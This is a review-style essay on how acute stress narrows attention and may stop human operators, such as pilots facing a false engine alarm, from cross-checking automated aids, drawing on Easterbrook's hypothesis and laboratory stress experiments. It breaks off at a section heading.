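# Attentional narrowing under acute stress and the loss of cross-checking of automated outputs

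## How stress could stop an operator from checking an automated aid

Attentional narrowing, or tunneling, is a reduction in the range of information a person uses. Psychologists have associated it with strong emotion since the 1950s, and it is one explanation for why operators of automated equipment sometimes act on a false alarm when the evidence against it is in plain view.

Suppose an alarm in a twin-engine aircraft indicates that the left engine has failed, while that engine's gauges show normal speed, temperature and oil pressure. A pilot who compares the alarm with the gauges has a good chance of not shutting down a working engine, but one who acts on the alarm alone will shut it down. Researchers have given pilots false engine warnings much like this one. A pilot may skip the gauges because fear has narrowed their attention to the alarm. This explanation combines several claims, and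 the evidence for them comes mostly from separate studies. Some put people under stress without giving them an automated aid, and others gave people a faulty aid without putting them under stress.

### Stress, time pressure and cues

Acute stress is a short-lived response of body and mind to a threat or demand that a person feels may exceed their ability to cope. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA, adopt a model in which a person who meets a difficulty judges both the difficulty and their means of dealing with it. As long as the person expects to manage, the heart beats faster, attention turns to the problem and performance may even improve. Dismukes and colleagues call the response stress only when the person faces a physical or social threat and is unsure of managing it, because the anxiety that follows disrupts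 attention and memory. The same engine alarm can therefore cause acute stress in one pilot but not in another who expects to handle it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, also makes the effect of stress depend on how the clinician appraises the situation. It distinguishes the brief, intense response to an emergency from the chronic stress of the job.

Time pressure means having less time than a task would otherwise take, and it can occur without acute stress. A clerk with ten minutes to fill in a fifteen-minute form may be calm. Acute stress can also occur without time pressure, as when a terrified climber waits out a storm on a ledge with nothing to do for hours. Emergencies tend to bring both. Laboratory researchers have also used time limits to produce stress, often without confirming that anyone felt stressed, which makes some of their results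 hard to interpret.

A cue is any piece of information a person could use in a task, such as a gauge reading, a sound or a line of text. Central cues are those the person treats as most important to the task, and peripheral cues are those treated as least important, wherever they are in the visual field. Even a gauge directly in front of a pilot is peripheral if the pilot gives it no weight. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that strong emotion reduces "the range of cues that an organism uses", as quoted in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007).

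Working memory is the limited capacity to hold and compare information over a few seconds. The pilot needs it to keep "left engine failed" in mind while reading several dials, and to notice that the readings do not fit with it.

### Automated aids and cross-checking

An automated aid displays an alert, diagnosis, recommendation or other output for a person to act on. An independent source is evidence that does not come from the aid and could show that the aid is wrong. Cross-checking means comparing the aid's output with an independent source before accepting the output.

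The alarm and the oil-pressure gauge can seem independent but rely on the same sensor. If that sensor is broken, the gauge will show the same error as the alarm, so looking at the gauge does not check the alarm.

An imperfect aid can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong output, as when the pilot shuts down the healthy engine. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when an engine is losing oil pressure but no alarm sounds and nobody looks at the gauge.

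Researchers attribute these errors to two habits, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires. Without a standard, researchers can't judge whether an operator who looks at a gauge every five minutes is checking it often enough. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

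Some definitions of automation bias include dismissing contradictory evidence as well as failing to look for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of studies of decision aids, separates the two cases. People may make commission errors because they never seek out other evidence, or because they notice it and give it less weight than the aid. Attentional narrowing could explain the failure to seek other evidence, but it does not explain well why a pilot would read the gauges, see that they disagree with the alarm, and still go with the alarm.

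### The explanation step by step

Applied to a wrong alarm, the explanation runs as follows.

1. The operator comes under acute stress and uses a smaller range of cues.
2. The aid's output is salient (it flashes, sounds or sits in capital letters in the middle of a screen) and it names the problem, so the operator treats it as a central cue.
3. Independent sources take effort to reach. The operator has to turn to another panel, open another page or ask a colleague. These sources become peripheral cues and drop out of use.
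4. Anxious thoughts occupy part of working memory, so an operator who does consult an independent source has more trouble comparing it with the aid's output.
5. The operator accepts the output and acts on it.

Stress does not necessarily narrow a pilot's attention to the alarm. A pilot who has learned to trust the gauges over the alarm, and to treat the alarm as a prompt to look at them, might keep watching the gauges under stress and miss something else. The narrowing would then protect the check. The explanation therefore depends on the design of the display and on what the operator has learned to regard as important, at least as much as it depends on fear.

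"Narrowing" may also be the wrong word for what stress does to attention. Dismukes and colleagues favor attentional control theory, which distinguishes a system that directs attention according to a person's goals from one that responds to sudden, conspicuous or threatening events. On this theory, anxiety gives the event-driven system more influence. That fits with an alarm capturing a pilot's attention, but it implies distractibility more than a fixed, narrow focus. A further alarm or a shout from the copilot would also capture attention, and if the conspicuous event were evidence against the aid, a stressed operator might notice it sooner than a calm one. Dismukes and colleagues expect that a pilot under stress might fixate on one task or be unable to settle on any, and they warn that the laboratory evidence does not follow a single pattern.

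Omission errors fit the steps less well, because an aid that gives no alert displays nothing salient to draw the operator's attention. Stress could still reduce the operator's routine scanning of the instruments, but the aid's output would not be what drew attention away from the gauges.

### The probability of acting on wrong advice

A short formula keeps the failure to look separate from the failure to understand. Let *e* be the probability that the aid is wrong. Let *s* be the consultation rate, the probability that a person consults an independent source, and let *d* be the recognition rate, the probability that a person who has consulted an independent source recognizes that it contradicts the aid. An operator catches a wrong output only by doing both, which happens with probability *s* × *d*. The probability of acting on wrong advice is therefore

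*e* × (1 − *s* × *d*).

The formula assumes that people who recognize a contradiction reject the aid's output. If they see the contradiction but still side with the aid, as in Skitka's case of discounted evidence, the true probability is higher than the formula gives. The values of *s* and *d* must also be those that apply when the aid is wrong, which may differ from how often the same person checks on an ordinary day.

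In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, the aid is wrong 5% of the time. Stress lowers the consultation rate from 0.8 to 0.5 and the recognition rate from 0.9 to 0.7. The middle rows of the table show what would happen if stress lowered only one of these rates.

| Hypothetical case | *s* | *d* | Probability of acting on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stress | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4% |
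| Only consultation falls | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.75% |
| Only recognition falls | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.2% |
| Both fall | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.25% |

The result rises from 1.4% to 3.25%, which means the calm operator acts on 28% of the aid's wrong outputs and the stressed operator on 65%. Taken alone, the two effects add 1.35 and 0.8 percentage points. Their sum of 2.15 points is more than the actual rise of 1.85 points because an operator who never looks at the gauges cannot misread them.

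Swapping the stressed values, so that *s* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.5, gives 3.25% again. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a count of how often people accept wrong advice whether those people failed to look or looked and failed to understand, so they also have to record where people looked.

The example also holds *e* at 5%. In a real emergency *e* may go up, since whatever damaged the engine may have damaged the sensors too. The pilot would then take more wrong actions even if their attention had not changed.

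### Rival explanations

Both rates can fall without any narrowing of attention. The main alternatives are these:

- The operator had too little time, and would have checked with another thirty seconds.
- Competing tasks, such as flying the aircraft and answering the radio, took up the attention that checking needed.
- The operator made a reasonable decision to save effort, because the aid is usually right and a check costs something.
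- The operator trusted the aid more than the gauges or their own judgment.

Time pressure and workload are the explanations that researchers most easily confuse with stress. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe a theory in which time pressure adds to mental load and so pushes people toward the aid, though they note that findings are mixed. The theory does not involve fear. Dismukes and colleagues point out that an overloaded person may deliberately drop the less important parts of a job, become anxious about failing at it, or both, which makes it difficult to tell which one impaired performance.

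Stress could lead an operator to check less through a sensible decision to save effort. A check prevents a wrong action with probability *e* × *d*, so (ignoring checks that wrongly cast doubt on a correct output) it is worth making when *e* × *d* times the harm from the wrong action exceeds the effort of checking. With the calm values above, the wrong action must be at least 22 times as bad as the effort of checking. With the stressed recognition rate of 0.7, the threshold rises to about 29 times. The check is clearly still worthwhile when the risk is a misdiagnosed engine. In less dangerous work it may not be, and operators who know that they read instruments badly when frightened have a sound reason to consult them less. Stress would then have lowered the consultation rate without narrowing attention.

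To separate narrowing from the other explanations, a researcher would have to vary stress while holding constant the time available, the number of tasks and the aid's record of accuracy. The researcher would also have to confirm that participants were really stressed, and Dismukes and colleagues ask for both physiological measures and self-reports. If stressed people consult the gauges less even with ample time and a single task, time pressure and workload can't be the reason. Stress would have no added effect if calm and frightened people with the same deadline skipped the gauges equally often.

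It is harder to rule out that operators skip the check to save effort. Moving the gauge next to the alarm should restore checking whether the cause is narrowed attention or saved effort, since it makes the gauge both harder to overlook and easier to consult. Raising the penalty for a wrong action should make operators who are saving effort check more, but it may also frighten them, which spoils the comparison. A better test uses cues unrelated to the aid, such as a light at the edge of the panel. If stress has narrowed their attention, operators should miss some of these cues as well, whereas if they have decided to rely on the aid, they should neglect only what it seems to make unnecessary.

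Operators' trust should be evident from what they say about the aid's accuracy before anything goes wrong, and how much they check the aid should change with its track record even when they are calm. Trust is also the most likely reason for a pilot to notice the contradiction and still follow the alarm. Stress might increase trust, in which case part of its effect on checking would come from greater trust rather than from attention to fewer cues.

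Even clear results on these points would not test the link between stress and the aid itself. Testing that link requires four groups, two calm and two stressed, with one group of each kind given an alarm that names the wrong engine. If the alarm draws attention away from the gauges under stress, as the explanation requires, stress should reduce gauge reading more in the groups that have the alarm. If stress reduces gauge reading by the same amount with or without the alarm, it makes people worse observers in general, and the aid plays no special part.

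## Easterbrook's hypothesis and two experiments with threatened danger

Strong emotion makes people and animals better at some tasks and worse at others. In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two shades to avoid an electric shock. When the shades were black and white, the mice learned faster as the shock got stronger. When the shades were black and gray, which are harder to tell apart, they learned better with a moderate shock than with the strongest one. Diamond and colleagues complain that later psychologists forgot the result from the easy task and drew a single curve, rising and then falling, for every kind of task. They also point out that nobody has a good objective measure of task difficulty, which makes a law about difficulty hard to test.

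In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, Easterbrook (1959) replaced the concept of task difficulty with the number of cues that a task requires.

### The 1959 argument

Arousal is how activated the body and mind are, which researchers infer from signs such as pupil size and sweating. Fear raises it, but so do loud noise and stimulant drugs, so arousal is broader than acute stress. Easterbrook claimed that people use a narrower range of cues as arousal rises. Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, explains how this one claim could account for both the improvement and the decline.

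Suppose a relaxed pilot landing a small plane uses ten cues. Four matter to the landing (airspeed, height, alignment with the runway and the sound of the engine), and the other six are things like a passenger's story and radio messages meant for other aircraft. With a little arousal, the pilot stops following the story, and the landing improves because fewer distractions compete with the needed cues for attention. It keeps improving until only the four needed cues remain. With still more arousal, the pilot stops hearing the engine, then stops checking the height, and the landing gets worse with each loss. Holding the wings level by watching one instrument takes only one cue, so a level of arousal that ruins the landing could still improve performance on that simpler task.

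Easterbrook's argument depends on the order in which cues drop out. If a pilot lost cues at random, the first one lost would have a 40% chance of being a needed one, and mild arousal would do harm nearly as often as good. The argument therefore requires peripheral cues to drop out first, so the hypothesis is only as clear as the distinction between peripheral and central cues.

In Kahneman's version of the Yerkes-Dodson curves, performance falls at high arousal on simple tasks as well as complex ones, whereas Diamond and colleagues hold that performance on simple tasks need not suffer. On Easterbrook's argument, it would suffer only if arousal got high enough to remove the last cue that the task needs.

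Kahneman has two objections to the hypothesis. First, it implies that drowsy people, whose arousal is low, perform badly because they take in too much, when it seems more likely that they aren't trying hard enough or haven't noticed how badly they are doing. The second objection applies directly to the frightened pilot. If arousal narrows attention, very agitated people should concentrate best, but everyday experience suggests that they are easily distracted.

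To resolve this, Kahneman borrows the psychologist Paul Wachtel's comparison of attention to a beam of light. The beam varies in both width and steadiness, so a narrow beam can still move around. A frightened pilot might use only two cues at a time but switch to a different two every few seconds, which would look like tunneling at any one moment but like distraction over a longer period. Kahneman considers the evidence that arousal narrows the beam much stronger than the evidence that it makes the beam unsteady. The unsteady beam resembles the distractibility described by attentional control theory, which Dismukes and colleagues prefer to narrowing as an explanation.

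### The evidence he reviewed

Easterbrook reinterpreted about sixty earlier studies rather than running his own experiments. The studies included hungry rats, people tracking moving targets, typists, telegraph operators and people memorizing series of items. Typing and telegraphy gave him a way to measure the range of cues. A skilled typist reads ahead of the letter they are typing, and Easterbrook took the length of that lead as a sign of how many cues the typist was using at once.

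In the studies closest to the pilot's situation, people did two jobs at once. In 1952 Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin had people follow a moving target continuously while watching for occasional signals at the edge of their vision. When the experimenters raised the pay for both jobs, people got better at following the target and worse at catching the signals. They had at least as much reason as before to watch for the signals, so indifference doesn't obviously explain why they missed more of them.

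In an experiment published in 1958, Bursill used heat instead of money. Youngling, who built a close copy of the apparatus, describes the experiment in a doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Thermal Environments and Sleep Deprivation* (1965). Bursill's eighteen participants, who were used to heat, worked at a mild 70°F (21°C) and at a humid 105°F (41°C). They had to follow a pointer that moved from side to side straight ahead of them, and respond whenever one of six small lights came on. The lights stood in an arc around them, at 20, 50 and 80 degrees to the left and right.

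The task was demanding. In Youngling's copy of it, the participant turned a knob with the right hand to keep one pointer on top of another that moved irregularly, making either 35 or 55 excursions a minute. The left hand rested near a key for reporting the lights. A light came on about six times a minute, at random intervals, and stayed on for 0.8 seconds.

In the heat, when the pointer task was hard, Bursill's participants missed more of the lights far to the side than those near the center. When the task was easier, they caught lights at every angle about equally often. They could therefore still see a light at 80 degrees in a hot room, but the hard task left them too little attention to notice it. Bursill called this effect a "funneling of awareness". Youngling points out that a researcher who had measured only how well people followed the pointer could have concluded that heat had no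 effect.

Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin varied motivation, and Bursill varied temperature. Neither experiment frightened participants or gave them any particular reason to feel that they couldn't cope with the demands on them. Both experiments also gave participants two tasks at once, and in Bursill's the loss appeared only when the central task was demanding, so workload was part of the cause. The results fit Easterbrook's hypothesis about arousal, but they don't establish anything about acute stress.

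### A simulated dive

Weltman, Smith and Egstrom tested the effect of perceived danger in an experiment published in 1971. They put people in a pressure chamber and led one group to believe that it was experiencing the conditions of a 60-foot dive. A comparison group had no such belief, and the pressure did not change for either group. Everyone worked on a central task while watching for a light off to the side.

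The two groups did about equally well on the central task, but the group that believed the dive was real detected the peripheral light less often and was more anxious. The difference must have come from what people thought was happening to them, since the pressure never changed, which rules out physical effects of compression, and both groups had the same two tasks, which rules out a difference in assigned workload. This comes much closer to isolating acute stress than heat or extra pay does.

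Two features of the experiment limit how far the result applies to a pilot facing a false alarm. The light was both off to the side and the secondary task, so the experiment doesn't show whether anxious people stopped noticing the edge of their visual field or whatever they considered less important. Some may have deliberately ignored the light to protect the central task. More importantly for cross-checking, the light had no bearing on the central task. A participant who missed it could still do the central task perfectly, whereas a pilot who misses the oil-pressure gauge has missed the evidence that the alarm is wrong.

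### Answering before viewing every option

In an experiment published in 1987, Keinan tested whether stressed people look at evidence that could change their answer. The participants were 101 undergraduates, 59 women and 42 men, aged 20 to 40. They solved multiple-choice problems with no time limit on a computer, which recorded whether they viewed every option before answering. Keinan threatened some of them with an electric shock they had some control over, threatened others with a shock they had no control over, and left the rest unthreatened.

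Both threatened groups were more likely than the unthreatened group to answer before considering all the options, which psychologists call premature closure. They also scanned the options less systematically. Having control over the shock made no difference to performance. How people scanned the options correlated with whether their answers were correct.

Keinan's task is closer to cross-checking than the dive is, because the unread options bear on the answer. Someone who likes option two and never looks at option five has missed information that could have shown option five was better. Keinan directly measured something like the consultation rate in the pilot example, one option at a time. The task also had no deadline, so an imposed time limit can't explain why people skipped options.

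People can still hurry without a deadline. Anyone threatened with a shock has a reason to answer early and get the session over with. Kahneman mentions a review by the psychologist Donald Broadbent in which several studies suggested that people in loud noise work faster but less accurately, even when nobody tells them to speed up. If Keinan's participants were rushing to finish, they would have read fewer options without any change in the range of cues they could use. Their reading times could help distinguish rushing from narrowed attention. People in a rush should spend less time on each option they read, while people whose attention has narrowed could spend as long as usual on a few.

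Stopping early is also sometimes reasonable. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of six options, a person who reads only four will have seen it two times in three. If they stopped because they recognized it, reading the other two would not have helped. Counting unread options doesn't distinguish this person from one who settled for a plausible wrong answer. The correlation with correctness suggests that the scanning mattered, although people who found a problem baffling may have abandoned the list and guessed wrong.

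The two effects of the threat suggest different changes in attention. Reading fewer options is consistent with narrowed attention, but jumping around the list suggests unsteady attention, which Easterbrook's hypothesis does little to explain. For an operator who has to compare several gauges, the unsteadiness could be as harmful as the narrowing. A pilot who glances at five dials in no particular order may fail to notice that the two belonging to the left engine both look normal.

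A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Decision making under stress* (2015), a short note on work by Szymon Wichary, Jörg Rieskamp and a colleague, reports that people under stress searched for less information and may also have combined less of what they found. A failure to combine information would lower the recognition rate as well as the consultation rate. The note leaves open when such shortcuts lead to good decisions.

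Keinan's experiment included no automated aid. No option flashed or came with a recommendation, and no source of advice had a record of being right. Participants who stopped early were settling for an option they had judged themselves. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a threat makes people consult less of the available evidence, but leaves open whether they would stop checking the gauges and rely on an alarm.

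### What makes a cue central

In the dive experiment, the light was peripheral in both its position and its importance to the task. A cockpit alarm may be central because of where it is, how loud it is, or how much the pilot relies on it, and it can be central in one of these ways but not the others.

There is good evidence that attentional narrowing does not depend simply on location. Kahneman reports that Bursill's participants still detected the outer lights when the peripheral task was emphasized. In a 1969 experiment that Kahneman also describes, Cornsweet found normal peripheral vision once the peripheral task no longer competed with a central one. She then made a peripheral cue useful by presenting it before a central signal, and people used the cue more effectively when the signal was associated with an electric shock than when it was not. A gauge at the far edge of a panel could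 similarly hold a frightened pilot's attention if the pilot has learned that its readings change before trouble occurs.

The probability of finding something at a source also affects how important that source is to people. Hockey found that noise shifted people's preference toward central targets, and he attributed their neglect of the outer ones to the low chance of detecting anything there. People seem to look less where they seldom find something. If an aid is right 99% of the time, an operator who cross-checks it against an independent source will find a contradiction about once in a hundred attempts, so users of a good aid learn that checking rarely turns anything up. On Hockey's account, the independent source should then be among the first things people neglect when noise or fear raises their arousal.

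Salience is harder to dismiss. Loterre, an online thesaurus of scientific terms, defines the hypothesis as a focusing of attention on the "most salient, central cues", as though "salient" and "central" meant the same thing. Broadbent separated them in an experiment that Kahneman recounts. He showed people pairs of words for a fraction of a second, one in heavy print and one much fainter, and told them which to identify. He lengthened the exposure until they could do it. Loud noise slightly helped them identify the heavy word but made them significantly worse at identifying the faint one. When the instructions made the faint word the important one, people in noise found it harder to resist the bold word next to it.

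If fear works like noise, an alarm could draw a pilot's attention away from the gauges even if the pilot considers the gauges more important. Other experiments with noise are evidence against this. For example, people in noise do better at naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, which requires them to ignore a conspicuous word. Houston and Jones suggested that fighting off the noise makes people better at suppressing all kinds of unwanted responses. A pilot who is afraid of crashing has no noise to fight off, and so might not get that benefit. Kahneman concludes that high arousal narrows attention and makes it less precise, so that people select fewer things and select them less well when the choice requires a fine distinction.

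Outside the laboratory, it is hard to predict what a frightened person will treat as central. In *Myths of trauma memory*, Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024) dispute claims that some expert witnesses make in sexual assault trials about how accurately people remember the central parts of a traumatic event. They accept that emotion narrows attention but dispute what it narrows to. Some survivors describe remembering the wallpaper in the room or the upholstery of the car. Different emotions bring different goals, and people attend to what serves those goals. Disgust can turn attention away from its cause. The survivors' reports are anecdotal, and memory is not a direct record of where someone was looking. They still make it unsafe to assume that a frightened operator will attend to whatever a designer considers most important.

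This uncertainty leads to an objection that the hypothesis is circular. Easterbrook wrote that the range has shrunk when people make less use of peripheral cues, which he glossed as "occasionally or partially relevant", but continue to use central ones. Suppose a researcher sees a frightened pilot staring at the altimeter and concludes that the altimeter was the central cue. By the same reasoning, anything the pilot stared at would have been central, even an object irrelevant to flying. If researchers decide which cues are central only after seeing which ones people use, no observation could count against the claim that people stop using peripheral cues first.

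Researchers can answer this objection by labelling the cues beforehand, as Bursill and Cornsweet in effect did. They changed the cue's purpose, one through emphasis and the other through its link to a signal, and the same position in the visual field stopped being a disadvantage. A researcher could also record what people look at when calm and use this to predict what they will drop under threat. The typist's reading lead partly answers the objection too, because it measures how much information a person is using without anyone having to label the cues. However, it can't show that people drop peripheral cues first, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters for the gauges.

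The definition of stress carries a similar risk. Youngling proposed calling a condition stressful once it reaches the level where peripheral performance falls while central performance holds up. Under that definition, stress always causes narrowing, because a condition that doesn't cause it doesn't count as stress. Experimenters can apply the definition consistently, as Youngling wanted, but they can't use it to test whether stress narrows attention. The dive experiment avoids this problem because the researchers had evidence of anxiety that didn't depend on the missed lights.

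### What causes the narrowing

Easterbrook attributed the narrowing to arousal. The evidence for this is that treatments with little in common except their effect on arousal seem to shift attention in the expected directions. Noise strengthens the preference for central targets, and loss of sleep weakens it. Callaway found that amphetamine tended to make people register peripheral cues less well and that atropine, which lowers arousal, tended to do the opposite.

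Heat may not belong in this group. Broadbent thought that heat worked through a different mechanism from noise and sleeplessness, while Youngling concluded from the same evidence that heat and noise had more in common. If Broadbent was right, Bursill's experiment supports narrowing but not Easterbrook's account of why it happens. Kahneman says researchers should attribute an effect to arousal only when several different ways of raising arousal produce it, and he notes that many applications of the hypothesis don't meet this standard.

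Motivation could also explain the narrowing. Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin paid some participants more, which gave them a reason to try harder, and trying harder at one task can mean neglecting another. Youngling likewise predicted that people in a comfortable room would improve on the central task and miss more lights if they were told to do as well as possible and knew their scores. Defenders of the arousal account can answer that money and encouragement also raise arousal. That may be true, but then a calm, motivated operator's attention should narrow just as a frightened operator's does, and fear is no longer special in explaining why people stop checking.

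Keinan's comparison of the two kinds of threat is weak evidence against motivation as an explanation. People who can do something about a shock presumably have more reason to make an effort than people who can't, but the two groups performed alike. The evidence is weak because both groups may have been trying as hard as they could.

The third possibility, which Davis and colleagues call the "attention magnet" account, is that an object causes the narrowing by itself. When a robber points a gun, witnesses look at the gun and later remember the robber's face poorly. Arousal might have narrowed their attention to the gun, but people also tend to stare at guns, and a gun would frighten them in any case. The gun would then cause both the fear and the staring, without either causing the other.

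This account does not easily explain the two experiments with threatened danger. The imagined dive offered nothing frightening to look at, and the threat in Keinan's experiment did not come from the answer options. Participants' own worries could still have drawn the missing attention to the danger rather than to the central task. The dive group's central performance did not decline, which makes that less likely, although the central task may have been easy enough to perform equally well with less attention.

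A cockpit alarm is much more like the gun. It signals the danger, it is probably what frightened the pilot, and designers make it conspicuous. A pilot may stare at it only because it flashes, in which case a pilot who felt no fear would stare at it just as much.

The kind of threat may also matter. Cornwell, Echiverri and colleagues (2008), in *Modality-Specific Attention Under Imminent But Not Remote Threat of Shock*, draw on theories of animal defense in which imminent, predictable danger fixes attention on its source, while remote, unpredictable danger spreads attention over the surroundings. They measured changes in the startle reflex and found that attention focused on a particular sense when a shock was imminent but not when it was remote. If the same holds in a cockpit, a pilot who feels an unexplained vibration might search the instruments more widely than usual, then fix on the left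 engine once an alarm indicates it. Later experiments test more closely how threat affects selective attention and working memory.

### When narrowing would favor the aid

Accepting an alarm takes only one cue, the alarm itself, while cross-checking it takes at least two, because the pilot has to compare the alarm with a gauge. In Easterbrook's terms, accepting is always the simpler task, and a pilot who is using only one cue can't cross-check at all. Whether that pilot then shuts down the wrong engine depends on which cue it is.

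Narrowing leads to a commission error if the one cue a pilot still attends to is a false alarm. A pilot who attends only to the oil-pressure gauge won't be misled by a false alarm, but may miss a real fire that the alarm has detected and the gauge doesn't measure. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people under stress will accept more wrong outputs only if the aid's output is their central cue, and will neglect more *correct* outputs if they give priority to something else.

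The central cue can be an expectation rather than something on a display. Aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it was the expectation of an attack. An operator who expects an attack could overlook a correct display for the same reason that another operator overlooks a gauge.

A researcher could test the prediction by training participants, before any threat, to treat one source of information as central. Half would learn to rely on the alarm and half on the gauges, with the same panel and plenty of time for both. The researcher would then threaten some participants from each half with a shock, give everyone a false engine alarm, and record where they looked. If priority determines what people still attend to under threat, the threat should reduce gauge reading among those trained to rely on the alarm but not among those trained to rely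 on the gauges. If the threat draws both halves toward the alarm, salience has a stronger effect than training, and teaching pilots to put the gauges first would not be enough to keep them checking the alarm against the gauges.

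## Laboratory tests of attention and working memory under stress

Keinan threatened people with a shock while they were choosing an answer. Many later researchers have instead used a mock job interview and tested attention or memory afterward.

### A mock interview before judges

In the Trier Social Stress Test, a participant has five minutes to prepare a speech about why they should get their ideal job. They then speak for five minutes to two judges and spend another five minutes on hard mental arithmetic, such as counting down from 2043 in steps of 17. The judges wear lab coats and give no encouragement, and the participant expects them to film and evaluate the performance. The control group does easier tasks. In *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress* (Duehnen, Vogel and colleagues, 2024), control participants spoke alone about a topic of their choice and counted upward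 in tens.

The interview raised participants' blood pressure and made them report more anxiety, tension and distress. It also raised their cortisol, a hormone that researchers measure in saliva. Heart rate and sweating rise within seconds of a stressful event and return to normal within minutes of its end, but cortisol stays high for 40 to 60 minutes afterward. Researchers can therefore use it to confirm that a participant's body is still responding to the stress while they do a task.

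Feeling unable to cope is part of what defines acute stress, and cortisol is a poor measure of it. *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress* reports that vigorous exercise raised cortisol about as much as the interview did. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) also counted only 27 of 41 people as having a clear cortisol response to the interview. Among those 27, cortisol correlated weakly with how stressed they said they felt and had no detectable correlation with negative mood or sweating.

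Cortisol does not seem to cause most of the effects of stress on thinking. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, compared experiments that stressed people with experiments that gave them cortisol. Stress impaired performance overall but the doses did not, although even a fairly small dose raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does.

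The timing of the tests also matters, because a pilot with a false engine alarm has to read the gauges while still in danger. In the experiment by Doroc and colleagues, participants began the main task as the interview ended and worked on it for about an hour. Their mood was worse than in a control session 15 and 25 minutes after the interview began, but not detectably different at 45 minutes. Their cortisol was still higher at 65 minutes, so they spent much of the task with raised cortisol but no detectable drop in mood.

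### Ignoring irrelevant information

In the Stroop task, which researchers have also used in noise experiments, people name the ink color of printed words. They take longer when the word "red" appears in green ink than when the word and the ink match, and the extra time shows how much the word interferes. The word doesn't help people name the ink, so if stress makes them drop the least useful cues first, as Easterbrook proposed, stressed people should show less interference.

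Chajut and Algom (2003) call this prediction the attention view and compare it with two others in *Selective attention improves under stress*. According to the capacity-resource approach, stress uses up the attention people need to be selective, so they become less selective, except with information that habitually comes to mind. Ironic process theory also predicts that selectivity will fail, and that the information people are trying to ignore will come to mind especially easily.

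In a series of experiments by Chajut and Algom, selectivity improved under stress, as the attention view predicted. But they did not confirm the stress with a biological measure, and nobody had validated their method of causing it. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas still included the study in their review because participants did a difficult task while others judged them, which usually causes a stress response.

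The result supports the explanation of unchecked alarms less than it seems to. Like the light in the simulated dive, the word doesn't help with the task, whereas the gauges would help the pilot. The word is also more compelling than the ink, since skilled readers can hardly avoid reading it. If the alarm is like the word and the gauge is like the ink, better selectivity would help a stressed pilot read the gauge despite the alarm.

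Duehnen and colleagues made the task more like the pilot's problem by using a distractor that carried useful information. Participants saw one letter, then a second letter in the same place, and pressed a key to identify the second. They were told to ignore the first letter, but in some blocks it matched the second 75% of the time. Participants used it as a hint in those blocks, where a mismatch slowed them by 100 milliseconds, compared with 63 milliseconds in blocks where the letters matched only half the time.

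In the first experiment, with usable data from 45 students, stress changed neither the size of this slowing nor how far people adjusted to the usefulness of the hint. The second experiment, with 71 participants, also recorded brain activity. The stressed group again did not differ significantly in behavior, or in early brain responses to the first letter. It did differ in a later signal that shows which hand a person is getting ready to move. Under stress, a predictive first letter produced less of this preparation.

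That suggests people under stress saw the hint as well as anyone but relied on it less. For a pilot, this would be like looking at the gauge but giving it too little weight. The evidence is only suggestive because the brain signal changed without any detectable change in behavior. The participants had also been told to disregard the hint, whereas pilots are trained to pay attention to their gauges.

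In a 2014 experiment by Sänger and colleagues, cited by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, stressed people were more distracted by interfering information. The estimated effect was large, at 0.8 standard deviations, but the estimate was so imprecise that the data are also consistent with no effect.

### When answering sooner looks like narrowing

Several studies have found less Stroop interference under stress, but Duehnen and colleagues point out that stressed people may be rushing, and so lowering their response threshold, the amount of evidence they require before answering. The same objection applies to Keinan's experiment.

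Suppose one participant waits until they are nearly certain and takes one second to name the ink color, which gives the word time to interfere. Another accepts less certainty and answers after 0.6 seconds, before the word has had much effect. The second participant shows less interference without having learned to ignore the word. Answering with less certainty should usually produce more errors as well as faster answers, so a researcher who reports only the size of the interference can mistake haste for narrowed attention.

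Requiring pilots to wait ten seconds before shutting down an engine would help a pilot with a lowered decision threshold, who might otherwise act before checking the gauges. It would be less helpful to a pilot whose attention stayed fixed on the alarm for the full ten seconds.

Shields, Rivers and colleagues (2019), in *Mild acute stress improves response speed without impairing accuracy or interference control*, separated these possibilities with a mathematical model in which people respond once accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. They used each participant's response times and errors to estimate separate values for the strength of attention, the height of the threshold, and the time spent outside the decision (mostly in carrying out the movement).

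In one study, 107 students put a hand in water for three minutes. The water was just above freezing for the stress group and lukewarm for the control group. Participants sat beside one another and could talk, which made the test less stressful. Cortisol in the stress group rose to 1.2 times its starting level, compared with the two or three times typical of moderate laboratory stress. Participants then reported which way a central arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows on either side.

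At first the stressed group responded about 23 milliseconds faster, but this advantage faded during the task. The side arrows interfered with both groups equally. The stressed group's estimated decision threshold was no lower than the control group's, and only the time outside the decision differed. In a second task, participants answered by moving a mouse. Both groups took equally long to start moving and followed similar paths, but the stressed group moved faster. Mild stress therefore seems to have sped up people's movements without narrowing their attention or making their decisions hastier.

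The researchers had expected stress to impair attention, so the result counts against the claim that all stress narrows it. It doesn't rule out narrowing in an emergency, where the stress may be much greater. It also doesn't show that thresholds stay the same under severe stress, because the Stroop studies open to the objection did not use this model. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis with stressors of several strengths to find out whether narrowing or haste appears first.

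### Holding and comparing information

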